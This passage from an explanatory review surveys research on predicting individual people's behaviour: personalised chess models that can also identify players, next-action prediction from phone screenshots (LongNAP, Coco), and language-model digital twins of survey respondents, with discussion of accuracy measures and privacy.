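| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

Fine-tuning on about 1,000 games made the predictions worse, probably because the model overfitted the small training set. Each row covers different people, but Maia's own accuracy barely changes from row to row. This suggests that the results improved because of the extra data, not because frequent players were easier to predict. The first column somewhat overstates the amount of training data. In the 5,000-game group, the median training set held about 2,400 games.

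Memorised positions don't explain the gain. By the fifteenth move, only 0.02% of positions had appeared in the player's training games, yet the personal models kept their advantage throughout the game. They also predicted both good moves and serious mistakes better. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest using the models for coaching, by finding mistakes that a particular player is likely to make but others at the same level usually avoid. They did not test whether this coaching improves play.

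In figures the researchers describe as representative, a personal model correctly predicts 55% of its own player's moves and 50% of someone else's. The 50% is below Maia's accuracy, so learning one player's habits had made the models worse at predicting everybody else.

### Why a predictable player is identifiable

This difference makes it possible to identify an anonymous player by running every personal model on the player's games and choosing the one that best predicts their moves. With 100 complete games, this method picked the right person out of 400 in 98% of cases, compared with 0.25% for random guessing. With ten games, it was right 86% of the time.

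An advantage of five percentage points adds up over many moves. In a game with 40 moves to predict, the player's own model would get about 22 right and another player's model about 20. Chance typically shifts this difference by four or five, so one game is weak evidence of which model is the player's own. Over 100 games, the expected scores are 2,200 and 2,000, and chance typically shifts the difference by only about 45. The expected difference grows in proportion to the number of moves, while the effect of chance grows with its square root.

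McIlroy-Young and colleagues derive a number of moves, m, that is enough to identify the player with probability at least 1 − δ:

m > (24 / ε²) × (ln n + ln(1/δ))

Here n is the number of candidates and ε is the relative advantage of the right model, which is 0.1 when accuracy rises from 50% to 55%. For 400 candidates and a 90% chance of success, the formula gives about 19,900 moves, or roughly 500 games. This guarantee is cautious, and 100 games were enough in practice. Because n appears only inside a logarithm, a pool of 40,000 candidates would need 56% more moves. However, the formula assumes that all the wrong models are equally poor, whereas a large pool is likely to include people who play very similarly.

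A personal model can beat Maia only by learning how the player differs from others of similar skill, and those differences help to identify the player. If nearly everyone at Ines's level would recapture after losing a piece, Maia predicts that move as well as a personal model does, and the move doesn't help identify the player. A single model trained on a group of similar players would reveal less about each of them, but it would also lose whatever is peculiar to one person.

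A companion paper, *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022), describes a program built specifically to identify players. It turns each game into a list of 512 numbers, and training brings the lists for one player's games closer together and pushes different players' lists apart. To identify who played a set of 100 anonymous games, the program averages their lists and finds the known player whose own 100-game average is closest. It doesn't need a separate model for each player, and it worked equally well on players who weren't in the training data.

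The program identified the right player among 2,844 candidates 98% of the time. Much of this accuracy came from the openings, since a simple comparison of each player's first five moves was right 93% of the time. Without the first 15 moves of each game, the simple method's accuracy fell to 24%, but the program's was still 86%. The program was right 54% of the time among 41,184 players, and only 31% of the time when it had to pick out top players from about 2,200 others of similar standing.

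Someone with two accounts could try to prevent them from being linked by playing different openings on each. When the researchers split one player's games as White by first move, the two sets looked, on average, as different as games by two separate people. But the player would have to give up familiar openings on one account, and few people would expect 100 games to be enough to identify them.

### Fewer games and stronger baselines

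Few people have played enough games to use the original method. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many games. The paper's system, Maia4All, works with 20 games, or about four hours of play.

Maia4All first trains a shared model on 1,100 "prototype" players with long histories, spread evenly across skill levels. Each prototype has a vector, a list of numbers that adjusts the shared model's predictions for that person. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes whose play is most similar and combines their vectors into a starting vector. The system then adjusts only this vector, using the new player's games.

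With 20 games from a player, accuracy rose from 51.5% for the skill-level model to 53.2%, about the same gain as fine-tuning achieved for people with 5,000 games. Going from 20 games to 500 added only another 0.4 points. Even then, the gain was much smaller than the five points that fine-tuning achieved for the most active players. The system also needed up to about 2,500 games from each of the other people it used as prototypes. Identifying players became easier too, and 20 games were enough to pick one out of 1,100 candidates 89% of the time.

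Personal models can also now be trained quickly enough to make in large numbers. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) trained a shared set of adapters for 47,864 chess players, with a vector for each player that determines how to mix them. This took about 13 seconds of computing per player, compared with 20 minutes for a separate model. Average accuracy was 59.0%, against 54.4% for the model without personal vectors. Given 100 of a player's games, the system identified the player among all 47,864 with 94.4% accuracy.

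General models of human play have also improved. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3, which predicts 57.1% of moves on a test where the original Maia predicts 51.6%. Maia-3 uses the players' ratings and the last few positions, but none of the individual's earlier games. The better general model thus improved prediction as much as training on thousands of a player's own games had. Some of what seemed individual when compared with the original Maia's predictions may have been ordinary human play that the model did not predict.

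Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, tested how much personal vectors add to a system built on Maia-3. The main measure was a score that improves when the model gives a higher probability to the moves people make. The vectors improved it by 1.1% for players rated 1000 to 2500 and by 0.4% for stronger players. For the stronger players, the model's first choice matched the move played 62.8% of the time with or without the vectors, and the vectors did not improve the score for nearly four in ten of these players. Most of the gain came in the first few moves of a game, which suggests that the vectors mainly recorded favourite openings. A new player's vector started to help after about 60 moves, or two games.

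These small gains don't show how much individuality is left to learn. Carlson trained only 32 numbers per player, while the 2020 method adjusted a whole network. Accuracy may also be a poor measure of style. If a player chooses two openings equally often, a model that always predicts one of them is right half the time but never predicts the other. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, found that vectors for 16 past champions raised accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%. Adding a search through possible continuations cut accuracy to 26.3%, but brought the overall mix of moves closer to each champion's. They caution that the search may have done this just by smoothing the mix, without capturing the player's style.

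Hanna tested whether personal models still work against a new opponent. He trained models of eight elite players without the games they had played against one another, then had the models play those pairings. With one type of vector, the distance between the simulated and real mix of openings fell from 0.55 to 0.44, where 0 means identical. The small number of real games would by itself produce a distance of about 0.32. Of the 40,320 ways to assign the eight vectors to the eight players, the correct one gave the closest match. But the same vectors did not improve predictions of who would win.

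### What does not carry over to office work

A chess model only has to rank the legal moves, usually a few dozen. Ines could accept the supplier's delay, ask for a discount, phone, consult her business partner or wait a day, and someone has to decide which of these count as different actions before a model's accuracy can be calculated. Omi and colleagues got similar results in Rocket League, a video game in which players use cars to play football, where personal vectors raised accuracy from 53.1% to 56.1%. Rocket League is much faster than chess, but their model still chose from a fixed set of 1,944 combinations of controls.

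Tang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and also tried their method on writing. They selected 30 authors with little published text and started each one's vector from those of similar, more prolific authors. With 2,000 tokens of training text, this improved predictions for 22 of the 30 but lowered average perplexity by less than 2%. The test measured how well the model predicted the next piece of text, which is closer to learning Ines's phrasing than her decisions.

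A chess player's basic goal stays the same from game to game, while Ines may want new clients in January and fewer by June. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats a person's later games as the test of whether a personal model remains useful. The 400 personal models passed a mild version of this test, since they were slightly more accurate on games from the final month than on the other test games. But a month is short, and the researchers had excluded players whose ratings varied widely, who were probably changing the most.

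Data is also much scarcer in an office. Twenty chess games contain about 800 decisions of the same kind, while Ines may deal with a late supplier ten times a year. Maia4All makes up for a player's short history by using the games of 1,100 people with long ones, which are easy to obtain because they are public. Doing the same for owners of small design firms would require access to hundreds of private mailboxes, including everything their correspondents had written to them.

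A chess program can grade every move, so a coach can tell a player's mistakes from harmless preferences. No comparable tool exists for most of what Ines does at work.

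## Predicting a person's next action from a month of phone use

A phone has no fixed list of possible actions, but a model can be limited to actions that the phone's owner has taken before. Matti, Dillenbourg and Novelli (2023) did this with one person's computer use in *A Click Ahead*. They recorded a week of key presses and mouse clicks and dropped rarely clicked buttons, which left 442 possible actions. A small neural network given the last five actions predicted the next one correctly 34.6% of the time. Such a model can't predict new actions, and a key press reveals little about what someone is trying to do.

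Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) abandoned the fixed list of actions in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*. Their system, LongNAP, writes its predictions in ordinary language, so it can predict any action that a sentence can describe. They call the task next action prediction.

### The task and the data

The history is a sequence of events, each pairing a short description of an action with screenshots. Given the last k events, the model predicts the next h. Shaikh and colleagues set k to 16 and h to 8. A description covers about 15 seconds on average, so the model uses roughly four minutes of phone use to predict the next two. For Ines, opening an email from the supplier would be one event, and the next events might be checking her calendar and messaging her business partner.

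The data came from the Human Screenome Project, which had collected about 170 million screenshots from the phones of 257 adults. The researchers chose 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day, and took 28 days of each person's record from March and April 2021. This gave them 1.9 million screenshots, covering 1,837 hours of use.

A program called NAPsack labelled the screenshots automatically. It removed near-duplicates and passed the rest, in batches of 60, to a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images), which wrote about 360,000 descriptions of what the users had done.

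To check such labels, the researchers recorded three ten-minute sessions on one of their own computers and corrected the descriptions by hand. Another model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, then scored how well NAPsack's descriptions matched the corrected ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored 0.70 when NAPsack had both screenshots and a log of clicks and key presses, and 0.60 when it had only screenshots. The phone data included no such log, so the lower score is the better guide to the quality of its labels.

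### How LongNAP makes a prediction

LongNAP consists of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B (a vision-language model with about 7 billion weights), a LoRA adapter, and a memory of the model's own earlier reasoning about the user. In the notation below, π is the model, "~" means the model generates the text on the left, and everything after the bar is in its context. In an example from Shaikh and colleagues, a user has just read the reviews of a research paper.

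1. The model receives the recent events, E, and writes a short text about the present: zʳᵉᵗʳⁱᵉᵛᵉ ~ π(· | E). In the example, the text notes that the user may revise the paper.
2. A search program, R, uses this text as a query to find entries in the memory, M: D = R(zʳᵉᵗʳⁱᵉᵛᵉ, M). The entries it finds mention that the user puts off writing, shares work out among coauthors and prefers to contact them on Slack, a workplace chat service.
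3. The model revises its reasoning in light of those entries: zᵖʳᵉᵈⁱᶜᵗ ~ π(· | E, zʳᵉᵗʳⁱᵉᵛᵉ, D). It now expects the user to message the coauthors and divide up the work.
4. The model writes the predicted actions: Ê ~ π(· | E, D, zᵖʳᵉᵈⁱᶜᵗ). These include looking through the results of recent experiments, opening Slack and sending the coauthors a list of tasks.

The search matches words and returns up to five entries. It strongly favours recent ones, multiplying each entry's score by e^(−0.5d), where d is its age in days. A day-old entry keeps 61% of its score and a week-old one 3%. If Ines pays her suppliers on the first of each month, the search would return last month's entry only if it matched the query far better than anything recent.

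### Training on what the user did next

The correct answer becomes available as soon as the user has acted. The reward is the judge's score for how well the predicted actions match the real ones, E∗:

r = sim(Ê, E∗)

For each moment in the training data, LongNAP goes through the four steps four times, and the results vary because its output is partly random. Gemini receives the four predictions together and scores each one. The training method, GRPO, then compares each score with the group's average. If the scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, the average is 0.25, so training makes the text of the last attempt more likely and that of the other three less likely. This applies to the reasoning as well as the predicted actions, so the model also learns to write queries that find useful entries. The reasoning from the best attempt goes into the memory.

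Training processes the events in chronological order, so the memory never contains later events. It makes ten passes through the data and empties the memory before each one. Over these passes, the texts from the first step shrank to about ten tokens and came to resemble search queries, such as "ice cream salted caramel youtube".

### What it predicted correctly

The researchers trained a separate LongNAP on each user's first two weeks of data, used the third week to choose the best version, and tested that version on the fourth. They compared LongNAP with Gemini 3.0 Flash and with Qwen, the model LongNAP is based on.

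| Method | Average score over 20 users |
|---|---|
| Qwen, recent events only | 0.18 |
| Qwen with retrieval | 0.20 |
| Qwen with ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash, recent events only | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash with retrieval | 0.27 |
| LongNAP | 0.38 |

Shaikh and colleagues count a prediction as well aligned if it scores at least 0.5, which roughly means that it has the right actions but may have some details or their order wrong. LongNAP's single predictions met this standard 17.1% of the time. When it made 20 attempts at each moment, at least one met the standard 36.3% of the time. The similarity between the 20 attempts also provides a measure of confidence. At the most confident moments, 25.9% of single predictions were well aligned, so an assistant that acted only then would still usually fall short of the standard.

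Users' average scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.46. One of the two highest belonged to someone who used the phone almost entirely to fill in online surveys. Gemini with retrieval already scored 0.42 for this person, so two weeks of personal training added only 0.04. LongNAP gained 0.15 for a user who looked at houses on a map during the day and switched between social media apps at night. A high score may therefore show only that someone's phone use is repetitive.

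The gain was also much smaller for people whose data LongNAP had not trained on. The researchers trained one model on ten users and tested it on five others, giving it a separate memory for each. It averaged about 0.26, against 0.23 for Gemini with retrieval. In the main test, models trained on each of those five people's own data had averaged 0.38, against 0.25 for Gemini.

The example below is a real prediction with a score of 0.42, slightly above LongNAP's average. It appears to come from a researcher's computer, not one of the phones. The user was watching cricket while checking a dashboard of machine-learning experiments.

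| | What the user did | What the model predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switched to the cricket tab and went full screen | Switched to the cricket tab |
| 2 | Clicked a thumbnail under "Key Moments" | Clicked the full-screen button |
| 3 | Pressed Escape to leave full screen | Clicked a channel logo below the video |
| 4 | Switched to the dashboard and clicked "Runs" | Pressed Escape |
| 5 | Returned to the cricket and went full screen | Clicked the video player |
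| 6 | Pressed Escape to leave full screen | Clicked the channel logo |
| 7 | Switched to the dashboard and scrolled through charts | Clicked the channel logo and pressed the space bar |
| 8 | Scrolled through the dashboard | Pressed the space bar |

The model correctly predicted that the user would watch cricket, but missed both returns to work, when an assistant might have been useful. All the real predictions in the paper score below 0.5. The researchers wrote the higher-scoring examples by hand to illustrate the scale.

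### Weights or context

Shaikh and colleagues give three reasons for not relying on ordinary fine-tuning. First, many important facts appear only once. If Ines sees a 2 p.m. meeting in her calendar, the model needs to use that fact immediately, and further training may come too late. Second, a model needs much more data to learn a pattern through its weights than from its context, so a fine-tuned model adapts slowly when the user's behaviour changes. Third, patterns stored in weights often fail to transfer to new situations, even when the model can easily use the same information in its context.

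The context may be too small for the whole history, and irrelevant material in it can make the answers worse. LongNAP is a compromise in which training teaches the model what to look for and search supplies the details.

In tests of this design on five users, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.32 without retrieval, to 0.30 without the reasoning, and to 0.34 when the training data was shuffled. For two of the five, removing retrieval made almost no difference.

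These results support the design, but they don't show that weights are a poor way to store a person's habits. LongNAP also trains its adapter on one person's data. Without retrieval, its input included nothing older than the last 16 events, but it still scored 0.32, well above the 0.20 that ordinary fine-tuning scored for the same five people. The two models differ most in how they were trained. Ordinary fine-tuning rewards the model for reproducing each label word for word, whereas LongNAP's training rewards any description of the right action. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that weights trained on the individual are especially effective for this task.

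Ordinary fine-tuning can work well on narrower questions. *ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) recorded more than 500 hours of computer work, mostly by students, and tested whether models could tell if the person needed help at a given moment. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1, with 8 billion weights, on 741 real examples raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 74.0%, while the same number of examples generated by a language model raised it only to 62.1%. The real examples came from a mixture of users, so the model learned when people in general want help.

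The choice of starting model matters too. *Architecture-Sensitive Supervised Fine-Tuning for Screen-Conditioned Action Prediction* (2026), a paper from the company AprioriLabs, describes fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights, after which its explanations of people's actions scored 0.78 for similarity to the recorded explanations. A different, larger model fine-tuned on the same data scored only 0.44. Without this fine-tuning, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.46 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.48.

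Written instructions can also substitute for a trained adapter. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built Coco, an assistant that watches the user's screen and decides when to offer help. In a test with simulated users, they adapted three models both by training an adapter and by repeatedly revising a list of written rules. The rules gave a higher F1, a score that combines precision and recall, for two models (0.48 against 0.46, and 0.43 against 0.31). The adapter was slightly better for the third.

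### How far to trust the scores

Gemini models labelled the phone data, supplied LongNAP's reward and scored the test, and one of them was also the strongest baseline. Part of LongNAP's advantage may come from having learned to make predictions that the Gemini judge scores highly, which the other methods had no chance to learn. LongNAP's weaker result on unseen users suggests that this is not the whole explanation, because the model in that test had also trained with the same judge.

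Two of the researchers also compared predictions by hand. LongNAP won 79% of its comparisons, Gemini with retrieval won 58.5%, and the fine-tuned model won 29.5%. This supports the ranking, but the raters were judging their own study. They also relied on the same machine-written labels, so they could not have caught errors in them.

Label errors would also keep even an excellent model's score well below 1. Descriptions based on screenshots of the user's actual actions scored only 0.60 against hand-corrected ones. LongNAP's 0.38 may therefore be closer to the practical maximum than it looks, although the 0.60 comes from a small test on a computer.

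The baselines are another weakness. The researchers chose Gemini 3.0 Flash because it had done slightly better than the more expensive Pro model in early trials, but stronger models have appeared since. *NextMe-800* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on a related task. A volunteer wore camera glasses for about 800 hours over 126 days, and the models had to predict what this person, or one of six people from another dataset, would do next. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0.32 and 0.34 for the next action, compared with 0.19 for repeating the last action. For the next ten actions, the models scored about 0.19 and repetition scored 0.14.

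These scores use a different scale from LongNAP's, and Meng and colleagues did not test LongNAP, so it is unclear whether a newer model with good retrieval would match it. The results do show how much of the score can come from predicting that people will continue what they are doing. Shaikh and colleagues do not report a repetition baseline.

More history helped the newer models surprisingly little. Their scores levelled off at around 50 past events, and scores for the briefest actions then declined. Letting one model search the person's older records raised its score for the next action only from 0.333 to 0.342. Meng and colleagues observed that models tend to continue a single activity, while people keep interrupting themselves because of something they see or think of. The cricket example shows the same weakness.

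The two groups also disagree about how to score predictions. Shaikh and colleagues found a language-model judge more useful than comparing embeddings. When Meng and colleagues checked both methods against human rankings, the best embedding model matched the human rankings on 93% of pairs, and the language-model judges matched them on about 90%.

### Wanted help and unwanted habits

A user may not want help with an action even when the assistant predicts it correctly. Coco's training signal measures more directly whether help is wanted. Ten people used Coco for a week, and Shao and colleagues counted a thumbs-up as a welcome offer, a thumbs-down or dismissal as an unwelcome one, and a request for help that Coco had not anticipated as a missed opportunity. Average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, six of the ten people received no offer they found helpful.

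In a separate trial on a researcher's computer, Coco first learned that a good time to offer help was when the word "TODO" was on the screen. By the fifth day, its rules distinguished filling in a "TODO", when help was welcome, from scrolling past one. The ten-person study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from users learning what Coco was good for.

People can also welcome help with something they later regret. Shaikh and colleagues give the example of a habitual procrastinator, who may not want a model that makes procrastinating easier. They have released SleepWalk, a demonstration assistant that uses a program to carry out the actions LongNAP predicts. If Ines usually browses furniture when she ought to be answering the tax office, such an assistant might open the furniture site for her.

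In *Before You Say It*, Samaradivakara, Danry and colleagues (2026) asked people which of their predictable habits they wanted to change. At MIT, they gave 14 people smartwatches that recorded their conversations for 7 to 10 days, more than 1,000 hours in total. A language model searched the transcripts for patterns with a condition, a behaviour and an exception. For example, someone might deflect when an authority figure challenges them, but not when a colleague does. The system added the relevant patterns to Gemini 2.5 Pro's context, without changing its weights, and prompted it to predict the person's likely next action in the conversation, such as agreeing, asking a question or changing the subject.

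Another language model scored the predictions from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.597 with the person's patterns, 0.502 with their past conversations in the context instead, and 0.463 with no history. It fell to 0.460 with another participant's patterns, so the benefit depended on using the person's own.

The participants then marked 114 patterns as habits they wanted to change. On the 912 occasions when one of these patterns applied, the system scored 0.858, compared with 0.607 for predictions without any history. So a system can be at its most accurate when it predicts behaviour the person would rather avoid. This doesn't prove that unwanted habits are easier to predict than others, because the system had selected occasions that fitted a known pattern, which favours high scores, and the researchers give no separate figure for habits that people were happy with.

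One participant tended to hold back ideas from a supervisor and simply agree. When the supervisor asked whether anything had been missed, the participant was predicted to offer a suggestion if their history was left out, and to approve the plan and add nothing if the patterns in it were used. The second prediction was correct. An assistant that drafted this person's replies from past behaviour would have written the same agreement, while one informed that the person wanted to change could have asked whether they had something to add.

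The researchers could not tell from the transcripts alone which response was right, so they had to ask the participants, who could read the patterns and answer because they were written in plain language. In interviews with seven participants several months later, some said that seeing the patterns had already helped them change. Some liked the idea of a private reminder from a watch, which they thought would feel less judgmental than one from a person. One worried that the system might misunderstand a situation and give badly timed advice. The study did not test whether reminders change behaviour.

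### Privacy

A month of screenshots can contain bank balances, medical results and private messages. Shaikh and colleagues obtained approval from Stanford's ethics board, trained their models on secure servers, and labelled the screenshots with Gemini through a Google service approved for health data. They acknowledge that an individual would find this very hard to do. They also expect people to disclose more to a system like LongNAP than their stated views on privacy would suggest, because recording takes no effort and the assistant is useful.

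Shao and colleagues propose running the labelling and training on the user's own device as models become cheaper. Until then, a small local model could remove private details before anything leaves the device, or an intermediary could prevent the provider from linking one request to another. Coco already does part of this. In its week-long study, it monitored the screen and adapted itself using a single consumer graphics card, and the researchers collected only ratings and requests for help. Shao and colleagues still warn that the same technology could be used for surveillance, for instance if an employer installed it.

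Keeping the data on the phone protects the phone's owner from outsiders, but the screenshots also contain messages from other people. Shaikh and colleagues do not address those people's consent in their privacy discussion. Participants in the smartwatch study had to tell the people around them about the recording and get their consent before each conversation. Ines could do that in a meeting, but she could hardly do it with everyone whose message might appear on her phone.

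## Predicting a person's judgements from their earlier answers

Researchers studying phone use have to decide whether two descriptions of an action match, but with a questionnaire they can ask a person and their digital twin the same question and compare the answers directly. In the broadest test of this kind, a team led by researchers at Columbia University ran 19 new studies on people who had already answered hundreds of questions about themselves (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*).

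### Nineteen studies of people and their twins

The participants came from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of 2,058 Americans. Each had answered more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of them took part in at least one of the new studies. The researchers had registered 164 outcomes in advance, including how willing people were to share a news article and how likely they were to apply for a particular job.

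To create each twin, the researchers put the person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, in GPT-4.1's context and then asked it the new questions. They did not train the model's weights in the main test.

They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the answers / range of the scale)

On a scale from 1 to 7, predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The correlation across people, also calculated for each outcome, shows whether the people who gave higher answers than others had twins that did so too. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

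| Source of the predictions | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| GPT-4.1 with no personal data | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| GPT-4.1 with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| GPT-4.1 with all the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy of 0.748 was only slightly higher than the 0.734 it scored with no information about the person. Adding hundreds of other answers to the demographic facts, which included age, income and political views, raised accuracy by only 0.002, which could easily be due to chance.

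The correlation rose more clearly but remained low. If the answers followed a bell curve, predictions with a correlation of 0.197 would rank two randomly chosen people correctly about 56% of the time, compared with 55% using demographics alone and 50% by chance. The correlation was slightly above zero even without personal data because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question.

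GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro did not significantly outperform GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 achieved the best correlation, 0.232, with the randomness in its output minimized. A summary about a tenth as long as the full set of answers worked about as well.

### Close predictions that don't tell people apart

Suppose Ines and three other people rate from 1 to 7 how willing they are to pay extra for faster delivery. The table compares their answers with three invented sets of predictions.

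| | Ines | Omar | Petra | Sam | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual answers | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | | |
| Same prediction for everyone | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Right order, but too high | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Right answers, wrong people | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 0.67 | 0 |

Predicting 4 for everyone is never wrong by more than two points, but it requires no knowledge of any of the four people. Peng and colleagues count the correlation as zero when the predictions don't vary. The predictions that rank people almost perfectly are too high for everyone, so they are exactly as accurate as predicting 4 each time.

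One of the Columbia studies, which asked how strongly people felt a lack of control, had a similar result. Replacing demographics with the full set of answers raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

A high correlation is not enough for an assistant. The predictions in the third row rank people correctly, but that ranking could be useless to an assistant because they give Ines a 4 when her answer was 2. An assistant using them would correctly treat Ines as less willing to pay than Sam, but might still book a courier that she considers a waste of money.

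The "wrong people" predictions have the right average and spread, so they would look perfect in a study of the group. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* similarly reports that, in a reconstruction of 12 behavioural studies, the twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which individuals differed from the average. That wouldn't help Ines, though it might be good enough for a courier company estimating demand.

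Predictions based on a person's writing can be misleading in the same way. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and asked the models to complete a 60-question personality test as each person would. For the trait of openness to new experiences, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50 points with the posts and 0.58 without them. Gemma, a much smaller model, had an average error of 0.49 with the posts and 0.47 without.

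GPT-4's error also varied widely between people. It was only about 0.2 points for the most open quarter but about 1.1 for the least open quarter. The median openness score across the whole group was 4.25, so a model that predicts high openness for everyone will look accurate on average.

The sample was small and the models were old, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current assistants would do. Testing newer models separately on people far from the average would still be useful.

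### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues identified five ways in which the twins systematically misrepresented people. One was insufficient individuation, meaning that the twins stayed too close to the model's default answers. Their answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. With every scale converted to run from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.252 from those of the people they represented, but by only 0.175 from the answers the model gave without any personal data.

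Another was stereotyping, which means relying on demographics instead of the more specific information available. If Ines's earlier answers showed that she dislikes new software, a stereotyping twin might still answer like a typical business owner of her age. The fully informed twins' answers differed by only 0.132 from those of twins given demographics alone.

That small distance is weak evidence of stereotyping by itself. Two sets of answers from the same model share its general tendencies, while people also answer inconsistently. A twin could therefore make good use of personal data and still answer more like its demographic version than like its owner. The nearly identical accuracy of the two versions is better evidence that the extra data made little difference.

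The twins also showed representation bias, as they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. There were ideological biases too, with the twins' answers expressing more trust in other people and more acceptance of hiring algorithms than their owners' answers did.

The last distortion was hyper-rationality, meaning that the twins' answers showed more knowledge and better reasoning than those of the people they simulated. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found an example with the same dataset. One task tests whether an unrelated number influences people's estimates of how many African countries there are. Twins built on the model Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases.

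The Columbia twins sometimes reproduced well-known research findings even when the people they were modelled on did not. In a classic question about organ donation, the twins strongly favoured whichever option was the default, but the people showed no such effect. In a newer question about green energy, only the people favoured the default. The model had probably encountered the organ donation study in its training text.

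The twins may have predicted poorly partly because the earlier answers contained little information about many of the new outcomes. Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard statistical learning program, to predict these outcomes from the same answers. Unlike the twins, it could also learn from other participants' responses to the new questions. Even with 650 people's responses, its correlation stayed below 0.29. The twins' correlation was about the same as XGBoost's with 180 people's responses.

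### Why the interview study looked more encouraging

The original version of the survey study by Park and colleagues, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), had reported much better results a year earlier. An AI interviewed each participant about their life for about two hours. The researchers then placed each transcript in a language model's context and asked the model to answer as that participant would on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

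The model chose the same answer as the person 68.85% of the time, while people repeated their own earlier answers 81.25% of the time when retested. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 85%, the study's best-known result. A model given only demographics scored 71% on the same measure.

The revised version of the study removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview and used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model predicted answers correctly 69.4% of the time when given the interview and 60.4% when given demographics. The demographic result was barely better than the 59.3% from always choosing the most common answer.

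The 85% can't be compared directly with the Columbia study's 0.748. Park and colleagues counted exact matches and divided the result by people's consistency, whereas Peng and colleagues measured how close the answers were and made no such adjustment. Park and colleagues also calculated correlations across many questions for one person and their twin, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across many people and their twins, one question at a time.

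A correlation across one person's answers can be high for reasons that have nothing to do with that person. Most people agree more strongly that they do a thorough job than that they are depressed. A model that reproduces this pattern will roughly match almost anyone's answers. Zhang and Ma calculated correlations both across each person's answers and across people for twins from the Columbia dataset. The correlations across a person's answers were medium to large, but most of those across people were below 0.30.

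The questions also differed. People often mention their work, religion and political views when they talk about their lives. Park and colleagues found that participants stated the answer to about one survey question in ten during their interviews, and gave the model a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. The Columbia studies covered subjects such as digital certificates for luxury goods, on which a personality test offers little guidance.

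The relevance of a person's earlier answers can matter more than their number. When Zhang and Ma used digital twins to predict personality-test answers, the most relevant part of each person's data worked nearly as well as all of it. Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, and accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. To predict whether Ines will pay for a courier, a few of her past delivery decisions might be more useful than hundreds of answers about other things.

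The revised interview study also tested for some of the Columbia distortions. When the model had only demographics, its answers matched its own generic answers 75% of the time and the person's answers 61% of the time. When it had the interview and other survey answers, it matched its generic answers 64% of the time and the person's 73% of the time. Rich data can therefore overcome insufficient individuation, at least on familiar survey questions.

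The same data did not help the model predict people's choices in five economic games, in which they divided or invested real money. Its predictions were no closer to people's choices than the average choice was. Park and colleagues suggest that people may describe their values without revealing how they act when money or reputation is at stake.

Three of the researchers later founded Simile, a company that develops such simulations, and the interviews are not public. But other researchers have also found benefits. In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026), digital twins predicted how individuals would rate health messages. Their accuracy in predicting exact ratings was in the low to mid 40s percent, compared with 24% to 39% for models given a plain prompt.

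### Whether fine-tuning helped

Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the original Twin-2K-500 survey. They hid the answers in each participant's questionnaire and trained the model to fill them in, hoping it would learn how one person's answers fit together. On the new studies, the fine-tuned model did not significantly outperform the original, and it was worse at following instructions for formatting its answers.

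They then tested Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on 10 million choices made by more than 60,000 people in psychology experiments. Centaur was more accurate than the original Llama 3.1 but less accurate than GPT-4.1.

Fine-tuning worked much better in the revised interview study. Park and colleagues trained an adapter for Qwen3.5, a model with 27 billion weights, on other participants' survey answers. Given a person's interview and survey data, the fine-tuned model was right 75.2% of the time, compared with 69.0% before fine-tuning and 72.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. A version trained on and given only demographics scored 62.2%, so the higher accuracy depended on detailed information about the person.

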